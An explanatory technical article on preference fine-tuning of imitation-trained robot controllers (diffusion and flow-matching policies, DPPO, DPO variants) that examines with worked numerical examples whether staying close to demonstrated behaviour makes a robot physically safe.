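# Keeping preference-tuned robot controllers close to demonstrated behaviour: what it does for physical safety

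## What is a preference-tuned robot controller, and what would make it physically safe?

A robot controller, which researchers usually call a policy, is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Many policies are now trained by imitation. Engineers record people using the robot to perform a task, then train a neural network to produce similar movements. Preference fine-tuning trains the policy further. People, or an automated judge, compare the robot's behaviours two at a time, and the training shifts the policy towards the behaviours they favour. This training usually includes a penalty or limit that keeps the tuned policy close to the imitation policy it started from.

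Staying close to demonstrated behaviour is appealing when a robot works near people, because the movements people demonstrated were presumably acceptable. Whether it makes the robot physically safe depends on how closeness is measured and what counts as safe.

Picture a robot arm at a table. It moves cups, one at a time, from a tray on the left to a rack on the right. Some of the cups hold hot tea. A person works at the same table and now and then reaches across it. (The arm is invented, and so are the figures attached to it.)

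### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person performing the task, often by steering the robot remotely. It pairs each observation, such as camera images and joint angles, with the action the person commanded at that moment. A twenty-second demonstration of moving a cup, recorded ten times a second, contains 200 such pairs. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used between 90 and 250 demonstrations for each of four real-world tasks, including pouring a liquid and flipping a mug.

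The standard way to learn from these recordings is behaviour cloning, which Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, trace back to 1988. The engineer adjusts the policy until the recorded actions become as probable as possible, given the observations that went with them. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, write this as

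$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(o,a)} \log \pi(a \mid o)$$

where $o$ is an observation, $a$ is the action recorded with it, and the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. The result is an imitation policy.

That sum has no term for the person at the table. If the demonstrators worked alone, the recordings contain no example of the arm waiting for a hand to pass, and the training gives the policy no reason to wait. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) points out that researchers generally evaluate recent imitation policies on task success and leave physical safety aside, because they assume that the workspace contains only the objects in the demonstrations.

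Mistakes also compound. If the arm grips a cup slightly off-centre, the next image it receives differs a little from any in the recordings, so its next action is a little worse, and the image after that differs even more. After a few steps, the arm may be out of distribution, meaning in a situation unlike those in its training data.

### From noise to an action chunk

Most current policies output an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot then carries out all or part of the chunk without checking its cameras again. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps before planning again worked best on most of their tasks, because shorter runs made the motion less consistent and longer ones made the robot slow to react. In one of their real-world set-ups, the policy issued ten commands a second, so eight steps would last 0.8 seconds. A hand moving at one metre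 per second covers 80 centimetres in that time.

Old observations do surprisingly little harm to task performance. On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues ran policies that computed a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. These did at least as well as the chunked policies. The benchmark measured task success, though, and a policy acting on an old image could miss a hand reaching for a pen.

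A diffusion policy produces its chunk by removing noise. For the cup arm, the procedure starts with a sequence of gripper positions drawn at random, which as a movement would be useless jitter. A neural network receives this sequence together with the latest observation and estimates how much of the sequence is noise. The procedure subtracts a portion of the estimate, adds a small amount of fresh noise, and repeats. After $K$ rounds a smooth movement towards the rack remains. In symbols, one round is

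$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $A^k$ is the chunk with $k$ rounds still to go, $O$ is the observation, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise estimate, $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ is the fresh random noise, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ set the size of each step. To train the network, the engineer adds known noise to a chunk from a demonstration and has the network predict that noise. Chi and colleagues used 100 rounds in training and 10 in operation. Those 10 rounds took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

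The original argument for diffusion policies was that people solve the same problem in different ways. Some demonstrators carry a cup to the left of a teapot and others to the right, and a policy that averages the two would drive the cup into the teapot. A diffusion policy can represent both routes and pick one. Pan and colleagues tested that explanation on 28 benchmarks and rejected it. Ordinary regression with the same network architectures matched flow-based policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, on most tasks and fell behind mainly on those that required high precision. Averaging 64 sampled actions, which should ruin a policy that mixes two routes, lowered success only from 0.97 to 0.95 on a block-pushing task and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a tool-hanging task. They instead attribute the policies' performance to repeated refinement of the action, combined with noise during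 training. So an imitation policy may settle on one route even where its demonstrators used two, and a tuned policy that stays close to it would then stay close to a narrower range of behaviour than people demonstrated.

Flow matching is the variant that Pan and colleagues studied. It blends a random sample $z$ with a demonstrated chunk $a$,

$$I_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z$$

and trains a network to predict the direction from noise to demonstration, $a - z$, at every stage $t$ between 0 and 1. In operation the policy starts from pure noise at $t = 0$ and follows the predicted direction in a few small steps until $t = 1$.

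Vision-language-action (VLA) models apply the same machinery at a much larger scale, and they accept written instructions such as "put the blue cups on the rack". *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three common parts: an encoder for the images, a large language model that combines images and instruction, and a decoder that outputs actions. One influential example, π0, was built from an existing vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). Its developers added 300 million parameters to produce actions by flow matching, then trained the whole model on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. It outputs actions in chunks of 50 and can control a robot at up to 50 actions a second. Google DeepMind released its latest VLA model in November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable.

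### Why people tune with preferences

Suppose the cup arm works well for a month, and then the person starts keeping papers in the near right-hand corner of the table. They now want the arm to stay away from there, but the demonstrations predate the papers, and many of them pass straight over the corner.

The engineers could record new demonstrations, but a task usually needs 100 to 200 of them, according to *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025). It is easier to ask the person to compare movements the robot already makes. Chen and colleagues simulated almost this case. Their policy had learned to push a block to a target, and the new preference was that the pushing tool stay out of a box in the bottom-right of the workspace.

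Other preferences concern speed, the shape of the path or the final position of an object. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tuned a real arm to pick up a cube and place it on a plate faster. With 150 labelled runs and no new demonstrations, the average time fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds, and the success rate stayed above 90% for most of the tuning.

Such feedback comes in preference pairs, each consisting of two behaviours and a label recording which one the judge prefers. The behaviours can be whole runs, short segments or single moments. Chen and colleagues used single moments, and a person labelled 1,024 pairs for each preference.

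To turn labels into something a training algorithm can maximise, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each behaviour a score, the reward $r$, and assumes that

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose path A crosses the corner with the papers and has a reward of 0.5, while path B goes around the corner and has a reward of 2.0. The model then predicts that the person prefers B with probability $e^{2.0}/(e^{0.5} + e^{2.0})$, or about 82%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. A tuning algorithm then trains the policy to get higher reward. Other algorithms train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model, as *RoDiF* (2026) does for diffusion policies with unreliable labels.

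The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction at 82%. The rewards therefore have no natural zero and no value below which a behaviour counts as unacceptable. If both paths pass a few centimetres from the person's face, the person can still prefer one of them, and that path gets the higher reward even though both are dangerous.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

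Chen and colleagues warn that a policy tuned only on the preference reward can overfit to it and lose its original skill. The arm might avoid the corner perfectly but no longer deliver cups. To prevent this, they add a divergence penalty to the training objective, which grows as the tuned policy differs more from a frozen copy of the original, called the reference policy. The penalty's stated purpose is to preserve performance on the original task, not to prevent injury.

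The usual measure of difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes $x$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With the natural logarithm, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $P$ puts more probability on outcomes that are unlikely under $Q$. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.

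Let the cup arm choose between two routes, one far from the person and one near. The reference policy takes the far route 90% of the time and the near route 10%. After tuning for speed, the arm takes each route half the time. The divergence of the tuned policy from the reference is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

Swapping the two policies changes the KL from 0.51 to about 0.37 nats. Researchers call the version that averages over the tuned policy's actions the reverse KL (0.51 here), and the version that averages over the reference policy's actions the forward KL.

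The formula depends only on the outcomes' probabilities. If the two outcomes were "red cup first" and "blue cup first", a shift from 90/10 to 50/50 would also come to 0.51 nats, without raising anyone's risk of a burn.

### Why a movement differs from a sentence

Divergence penalties were already common in training language models, where someone can read a harmful sentence and delete it before anyone acts on it. Li and colleagues point out that no filter can correct an unsafe robot action after the fact, and that a check that is too slow can make even a correct decision useless.

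The effect of a command also depends on dynamics, the physics of moving masses. An arm keeps moving while it brakes. If the cup arm travels at 1 metre per second and can slow by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 centimetres to stop. Rho and colleagues achieved a speed-up of 1.83 times. If the cup arm sped up by that factor along the same path, it would need about 33 centimetres. The energy available in a collision would also grow by a factor of about 3.3, because braking distance and energy both increase with the square of the speed. A user who prefers the faster of two runs may not have considered either effect.

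Whether a robot's action causes harm also depends on the situation, including who is nearby. When the robot is carrying a hot drink, a chunk of actions that exactly repeats a demonstration is harmless over an empty table but can scald someone whose hand has moved into the path. Contact is more dangerous at walking pace with a full cup than at a crawl with an empty one.

### Four things "safe" can mean

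For this reason, a safety constraint is a condition on the state of the physical world. For the cup arm, the constraint might be that the gripper must not move while a hand is within 20 centimetres of it. Anyone who knows the gripper's speed and its distance from the hand can check this without comparing the arm's behaviour to a reference policy. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, contains several rules of this form, based on the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2:2025. One caps speed at 30% of the maximum when a person is closer than 1.0 metre. Other constraints limit the force of contact. *ISO/PAS 5672:2023*, a specification that *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) cites, covers how to measure forces and pressures when a robot touches a person.

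A statement that the cup arm "respects" its 20-centimetre constraint can still mean four different things.

Physical safety can mean a low average number of violations. The engineers count every time step in which the gripper moves too close to a person's hand, and they claim that the average total per run stays under some limit. That average doesn't show how the violations are spread across runs. A policy that breaks the constraint for a single step in each of 100 runs averages one violation per run, and so does a policy that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and then spends 100 steps, or ten seconds, moving right beside the person's hand.

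A low probability of violation means that the gripper breaks the constraint in only a small share of runs. The policy with the ten-second lapse breaks it in 1% of runs and the policy with the brief lapses in 100%, although many people would rather sit beside the second. A tight enough limit on average cost also limits this probability. Every run with a violation has a cost of at least one unit, so if the average cost is 0.01, at most 1% of runs contain a violation. If the average cost is one unit, every run could contain one. Small probabilities also add up over many runs. At 1% per run, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent runs is 63%.

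A mathematical proof can guarantee no violation under stated assumptions. Methods such as control barrier functions, which test each command against a safety condition, aim to provide this guarantee. For the cup arm, the claim might be that the gripper is always at rest before a hand comes within 20 centimetres, provided that hands move no faster than 2 metres per second, the sensors locate them within a stated error and delay, and the brakes perform to specification. The claim covers every run that meets these conditions, including untested ones. It no longer applies when a sleeve hides the hand from the camera.

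The last kind of safety claim is that no violations were observed in tests. The engineers run the arm 300 times and see none. If the true rate were 1% per run, 300 clean runs would still happen about 5% of the time, so the test rules out rates much above 1% but not lower ones. At a 1% rate, an arm that moves 1,000 cups a day would break the constraint about ten times a day. This reasoning also assumes that the test runs resemble later use. If nobody reached across the table during the tests, they provide little evidence about what happens when somebody does.

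A design aim is weaker than any of these. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that detect people entering the robot's operating area and are meant to stop work in response, but adds that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". This description does not include how often the robot fails to stop.

A divergence penalty controls how far apart two distributions over actions are, measured in nats. The four safety claims concern speeds, distances and forces at a table where someone is working, so the penalty does not directly establish any of them. Can staying close to demonstrated behaviour still serve as a proxy for low average cost, a low probability of violation, no violation under stated assumptions, or at least a clean record in tests?

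## How do human preferences change an imitation-trained policy?

Whether closeness to the reference policy can stand in for safety depends partly on how the tuning method accounts for it. Some methods add an explicit penalty for departing from the reference policy. Others build the reference policy into the loss, where the labels affect how strongly it constrains the tuned policy. One widely used method doesn't use a reference policy at all.

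Engineers who have fitted a reward model to the labelled pairs then apply reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Those who skip the reward model usually use direct preference optimisation (DPO).

### Reinforcement learning on a learned reward

Suppose the cup arm's engineers have fitted a reward that is low for paths over the papers. The standard objective for the tuned policy $\pi$ is then

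$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[r(o,a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is the price of one nat of divergence. At $\beta = 0.5$, moving 2 nats away from the reference pays off only if the average reward rises by more than 1.

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward $J$ by following the policy gradient,

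$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and $R_t$ for the reward the robot collects from step $t$ onwards. In practice, engineers subtract the reward expected from that situation from $R_t$, so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable and others become less probable.

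The formula needs the probability of the chosen action, which a diffusion policy does not supply. Many different sequences of noise can end in the same action chunk, and the chunk's probability is a sum over all of them. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) gives this as the reason standard policy-gradient algorithms cannot tune a diffusion policy directly.

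The solution came from image generation. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats denoising as a series of decisions. Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, placed that series inside the robot's sequence of movements and called the method DPPO. At each denoising step, the state is the current observation and a partly denoised chunk, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner chunk. The intermediate steps earn no reward. After the last step, the robot carries out the clean chunk and receives any reward that follows. Denoising then starts again from a new observation and fresh noise.

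Each round draws its result from a Gaussian distribution whose mean comes from the network and whose spread the engineer sets, so its probability is easy to compute. The policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{k} \mid a_t^{k+1}, o_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t^k$ is the chunk with $k$ rounds still to go. The update pulls the network's predicted mean towards denoising steps that preceded a good result and pushes it away from steps that preceded a bad one.

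This makes the sequence of decisions much longer. Suppose the cup arm takes 20 seconds to move a cup and receives ten commands a second, in chunks of eight. The policy then produces 25 chunks. With ten denoising rounds per chunk, it makes 250 decisions, and the only reward may arrive at the end. Earlier researchers had expected policy gradients to fail for this reason.

Ren and colleagues kept training stable in several ways. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that compares each step's probability under the new policy with its probability under the policy that collected the data. Once that ratio has moved a set fraction away from 1 in the rewarded direction, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. They also gave less weight to the early, noisy rounds, and estimated the expected reward from the observation alone, without the half-finished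 chunk. They often tuned only the last rounds, for example 10 out of 20, and they kept the noise in each round above a minimum so that the policy kept exploring.

DPPO exceeded 90% success on a simulated task in which two arms hand over an object. Ren and colleagues knew of no earlier reinforcement learning method that had passed 50%. They also pre-trained a policy on 50 simulated demonstrations of a furniture assembly task and tuned it in simulation. The tuned policy succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on a real arm without further training. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) also uses DPPO to tune a humanoid's diffusion policy in simulation.

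DPPO has no penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. It stops a batch of updates when the KL divergence reaches 1, but it measures that divergence from the policy that collected the latest data, so small permitted steps can add up. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, 1 nat corresponds to a shift of about 1.4 standard deviations, and ten such shifts in the same direction leave the policy 100 nats from where it began.

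Ren and colleagues left out the penalty because they found that diffusion policies explore near the demonstrations without it. Each denoising round adds noise but also pushes the result back towards movements like those in the training data. Their plots of an obstacle-avoidance task show this at the first iteration of tuning. The tendency comes from the architecture, and nothing in the objective enforces it later in tuning.

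For comparison, the researchers tuned a simpler policy that outputs a single Gaussian and lacks that tendency. After tuning, it assembled the furniture in 88% of simulated runs but in none of the real ones, where it moved jerkily. When they added a loss that kept the policy close to its original behaviour, success fell to 53% in simulation but rose to 50% in real runs. This loss preserved smooth movement, which the reward did not measure.

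The rewards in these experiments came from completing the task or from standard locomotion scores. *FDPP*, the block-pushing work described earlier, extends the method to a reward learned from human preferences and restores an explicit KL penalty.

### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO for language models, starting from the penalised objective above. For any reward, the policy that maximises that objective is

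$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)\, e^{r(o,a)/\beta}$$

where $Z(o)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for $r$ and substitute it into the objective, which turns into $\beta \ln Z(o) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

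The best policy is therefore the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted. Suppose the cup arm's reference policy takes the path over the papers 80% of the time and the detour 20%, with the same rewards as before (0.5 for the papers and 2.0 for the detour). The best policy then takes the detour 25% of the time at $\beta = 5$ and 83% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. A path that the reference policy never takes still has zero probability, however high its reward.

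Solving for the reward gives

$$r(o,a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)} + \beta \ln Z(o)$$

Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only reward differences, $\ln Z(o)$ cancels if both behaviours start from the same observation. What remains contains only policies, so engineers can fit the tuned policy to the labels directly. For a preferred action $a^w$ and a rejected action $a^l$, the loss is

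$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w \mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^w \mid o)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^l \mid o)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The reference policy sits in the two denominators. No separate term charges for divergence, so closeness is implicit in the loss.

Suppose a person prefers the cup arm's detour to its path over the papers, and $\beta = 0.5$. The policy is described by a single number $z$, the log of the detour's probability divided by that of the path over the papers, which starts at $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$. The tuned policy still equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0) = 0.69$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(0) = -0.25$. With a learning rate of 2, one update raises $z$ by 0.5 to $-0.89$, which increases the detour's probability from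 20% to 29% and reduces the loss to 0.58. A second update on the same label raises the probability to 39%. Its gradient is smaller because the policy now gives the detour more probability than the reference does.

The result of this training depends on the labels. If people prefer the detour 82% of the time, as the two rewards imply, the average loss is lowest when the arm takes the detour 83% of the time, as the formula for $\pi^*$ gave. If every label favours the detour, the loss keeps falling until the arm never takes the other path, whatever the value of $\beta$. The reference policy therefore limits how far the tuned policy moves away from it only to the extent that the labels disagree or the engineers stop training early.

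### From probabilities to denoising errors

DPO also needs the probability of an action. The common substitute for diffusion models is the error the network makes when it predicts noise. *FlowCPO* (2026) describes this error as a proxy based on a lower bound on the log-probability. As in the original training, the engineer adds known noise to a chunk, here the preferred one, and measures the squared error of both the tuned and the reference network. A low error means that the chunk resembles what the network would produce. The engineer does the same for the rejected chunk. With $e$ for squared error, the form that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, write out is

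$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\big(e_\theta^{l} - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^{l}\big) - \big(e_\theta^{w} - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^{w}\big)\Big]\right)$$

averaged over noise levels. Flow-matching policies use the error in the predicted direction from noise to action instead. Because their sampling is deterministic once the starting noise is set, they have no step-by-step probabilities from which to derive such a loss. *Linear-DPO* (2026) supplies them by replacing the deterministic process with a random one that has the same distribution at every stage.

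The loss depends on a difference, so it can be lower for a policy that has become worse at producing the movement people preferred. Suppose the reference network has an error of 1.0 on both chunks. One tuned policy has errors of 0.8 on the preferred chunk and 1.3 on the rejected one, so the bracket equals 0.5. Another has errors of 1.2 and 2.0, so its bracket equals 0.8. The second policy gets the lower loss, although its error on the preferred chunk is higher than the reference network's. Fu and colleagues observed both errors rising in this way in image models during training.

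On a robot, the result can be a movement that nobody has labelled. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, describe policies that drift to implausible commands far from both the preferred and the rejected action. Their remedy is an explicit penalty. Write $r_\theta$ for half of $\beta$ times the amount by which the tuned policy's error on an action is lower than the reference's. The penalty for that action is

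$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(r_\theta) + \ln \sigma(-r_\theta)\right]$$

The penalty is smallest, at 0.69, when the two errors are equal, and rises to 1.13 when $r_\theta$ is 2 or $-2$. In tests that tuned a two-armed robot on four tasks, including inserting a USB plug and packing a pencil case, the method had the highest success rate of the five compared. The tests ran 100 trials for each of three training seeds. However, the penalty applies only at actions in the training data, and after each round of tuning the latest policy becomes the new reference.

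### When the robot cannot replay the situation

A language model can answer the same prompt twice to produce two answers for comparison, but if the cup arm spills tea on the papers, nobody can return the table to its earlier state and try the other path. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, identify this irreversibility as one of two obstacles to applying preference methods to vision-language-action (VLA) models.

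Their method therefore labels single actions instead of pairs. A person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. The ten actions before the takeover count as undesirable, and the person's corrections and the remaining actions count as desirable. The training then maximises

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(r_\theta - z_0) & \text{for desirable actions} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(z_0 - r_\theta) & \text{for undesirable actions} \end{cases}$$

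where $r_\theta$ is now the log of the action's probability under the tuned policy divided by its probability under the reference, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two policies, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The form comes from an earlier language-model method called KTO, which borrows from Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people judge gains and losses.

The formula only partly supports Xia and colleagues' description of $z_0$ as a penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. A larger divergence lowers the value of a desirable action but raises the value of an undesirable one, so $z_0$ works more like a moving baseline than a constant penalty for drift. The reference also changes, because each new round of deployment starts from the latest policy. After several rounds, the loss therefore measures closeness to a more recent policy rather than to the original demonstrations.

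The other obstacle concerns models that output actions as tokens, the way a language model outputs words. If each token stands for a one-centimetre range of gripper positions and the correct position is 10 centimetres, then 11 centimetres and 40 centimetres are equally wrong as token predictions, but only the 40-centimetre prediction is likely to make the gripper hit something. Xia and colleagues convert the predicted tokens back into positions, measure their distance from the recorded action, and use that distance to set the weights. A desirable action counts for more when the policy is far from reproducing it, and an undesirable action counts for more when the policy is still close to repeating it.

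Xia and colleagues tested the method on OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, with 50 recorded interactions for each of four simulated tasks. Average success rose from 40.5% to 48%. KTO without the reweighting reached 43.5%. Ordinary DPO, with rejected actions made by adding random noise to the policy's own, fell to 37%, which they attribute to the lack of real mistakes in its data. On a real arm that had to fit a square onto a peg, success rose from 65% to 85%, and from 25% to 55% when they moved the peg. Each success rate on the real arm comes from 20 trials, so the rise from 65% to 85% is only four more successes and could be chance.

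Another answer is to rebuild the situation by hand. In the work by Wu and colleagues, the robot backs up to a point just before the mistake, and the operator resets the objects using an image from that moment, shown in a headset. The operator then demonstrates the correct movement. If the objects can be put back where they were, the mistaken and correct movements form a true pair with the same starting point.

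### Wrong labels

People get tired, disagree and change their minds, so some labels are wrong. *RoDiF* combines a defence against this with a different way of handling probabilities. DPPO treats each denoising round as a separate action. *RoDiF* treats the whole chain of rounds as one action, and the starting noise becomes part of the state. The chain's probability is a product of Gaussians, so its logarithm is a sum that a computer can calculate exactly:

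$$\ln \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \frac{p_\theta(a^{k-1} \mid a^{k}, o)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^{k-1} \mid a^{k}, o)}$$

This ratio goes into the DPO loss in place of the noise errors. Closeness is implicit, as in ordinary DPO.

People label whole runs, and the method assumes that every moment of the preferred run was better than the matching moment of the rejected one. For example, people could prefer a run in which the cup arm avoids the papers but passes close to the person's hand for half a second, and the method would count that half-second as better too. After the first few movements, the two runs also involve different situations, so the term $\ln Z(o)$ no longer cancels exactly.

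Ordinary DPO trains the policy to satisfy every label. *RoDiF* counts how many labels the policy satisfies and requires only a share $1-\gamma$ of them. With 100 labels and $\gamma = 0.3$, the policy has to satisfy about 70, and training pushes it less and less to satisfy the others.

The tests used five simulated tasks in which the preference concerned how the robot did the job, such as passing obstacles on the left. The researchers then reversed some of the labels. The obstacle results were the strongest:

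| Obstacle task | Reached the goal | Passed on the preferred side |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 78% | 20% |
| Tuned, all labels correct | 88% | 88% |
| Tuned, 30% of labels reversed | 84% | 84% |

On this task, however, the researchers chose $\gamma$ to suit the share of labels they had reversed, and an engineer with real labels would not know what share were wrong. On three other tasks they kept $\gamma$ at 0.45, and the gains were smaller. For example, the rate of stacking blocks in the preferred order rose from 26% to 52% with correct labels and to 41% with 30% of the labels reversed. Tuning could also lower overall success. On the pushing task, it fell from 58% to 53% while use of the preferred arrangement rose from 20% to 68%.

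The results in the obstacle task also depended on $\beta$, which sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference policy. At $\beta = 1$, the policy kept its original behaviour. At very small values, it moved less smoothly and collided with obstacles. The best setting was 0.1. Staying close to the reference helped prevent collisions in this task, where the reference policy had learned from people steering around the same obstacles.

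### Letting a simulator choose

Preference pairs can also come from a simulator instead of human judges, as in *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which built them from simulated safety scores. The work was motivated by the fact that a planned path can lie within a few centimetres of a human driver's path and still leave the lane while overtaking. Similarly, when the car ahead brakes, stopping two metres beyond where the human stopped is much worse than stopping two metres short of it, but a standard imitation loss penalises the two errors equally.

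Their policy chooses among 8,192 fixed candidate paths, so it has an exact probability for each and needs no denoising proxy. The simulator scores a path as

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

where $NC$ is avoidance of at-fault collisions, $DAC$ is staying on the drivable area, $EP$ is progress, $TTC$ is the time left before a possible collision, and $C$ is comfort. Because the first two terms multiply the rest, a path that scores zero on either gets zero overall, however much progress it makes.

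Shang and colleagues first trained the policy on a blend of this score and similarity to human driving, and then applied DPO. They sampled 1,024 paths for each scene. The preferred path was the one with the best blended score, and the rejected path was the one closest to the human's among those with a safety score below 0.3. DPO therefore trained the policy to avoid paths that looked human but were dangerous.

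On about 12,000 test scenes in which other road users do not react to the car, DPO raised the average score from 88.8 to 90.0 out of 100. Using the lowest-scoring path as the rejected one raised it only to 89.3. The collision component rose from 97.9 to 98.5, closing a little over a quarter of the gap to 100. Human drivers scored 94.8 overall and 100 on collisions. On a separate benchmark where the policy drives whole routes in simulation, it completed 31% without a violation, compared with 30% for the best baseline.

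*DriveDPO* limits drift through the reference policy in the DPO loss, an explicit KL term, and the blended loss from the first stage, which continues during tuning. The KL term matters more here than with human labels, because the simulator always ranks the same two paths the same way, and the DPO loss alone does not stop drift when labels are unanimous. Similarity to human driving also contributed to safety. Before DPO, a version trained only on the safety score did worse on collisions than one trained only on human driving (95.3 against 97.6), even though the safety score includes collisions.

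Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NeurRAFT*, apply preference tuning to a robot arm. They argue that a planner trained only on successful paths never encounters a near miss, so it cannot learn to tell one from a safe path. Their planner generates several paths, a geometric model of the scene measures how far each stays from the obstacles, and DPO shifts the planner towards paths with larger clearances, all without human labels. The deployed system still checks its candidate paths against a surface reconstructed from depth-camera data before it picks one.

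## How is closeness to demonstrations measured and enforced?

The standard objective subtracts a KL divergence between the tuned policy and the reference policy. Engineers cannot calculate that divergence exactly for a diffusion policy, so they penalise a computable upper bound on it. Some other methods freeze the imitation policy and change only its inputs or outputs. Others limit how far each training update can move the policy.

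### An upper bound in place of the divergence

Summed over all the denoising chains that end in it, the probability of a finished action chunk $a^0$ is

$$p_\theta(a^0 \mid o) = \int p(a^K) \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, o)\; da^1 \cdots da^K$$

Here $K$ is the number of denoising rounds and $a^K$ is the starting noise. The KL divergence requires the logarithm of this integral for both policies, which has no closed form because the integral involves $K$ passes through a neural network.

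Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, got around this for image generators by comparing whole denoising chains. As in *RoDiF*, the logarithm of a chain's probability is a sum with one term per round. Both policies draw their starting noise from the same distribution, so that term cancels. The divergence between chains is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{a^k \sim p_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, o)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, o)\big)\Big]$$

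The whole chain includes the finished chunk, so it is at least as easy to tell the two policies apart from the chain as from the chunk alone. The divergence between chains is therefore never smaller than the divergence between finished chunks.

In each round, the two policies draw from Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma_k$ but different means, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a single coordinate, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities at a point $a$ is

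$$\frac{(a-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})^2 - (a-\mu_\theta)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

Averaged over draws from the tuned policy, the first square comes to $\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_\theta - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})^2$ and the second to $\sigma_k^2$. Only the squared difference of the means is left, which gives the bound

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right]$$

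Engineers calculate the bound by feeding the same half-denoised chunk to both networks and measuring how far apart the predicted means are. Chen and colleagues extended it to robot policies.

The bound can be much larger than the true divergence. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The tuned policy aims 2 centimetres further left than the reference in the first round and 2 centimetres further right in the second. The shifts cancel, so the finished movements have the same distribution as the reference's and the true divergence is zero, but the bound is 1 nat.

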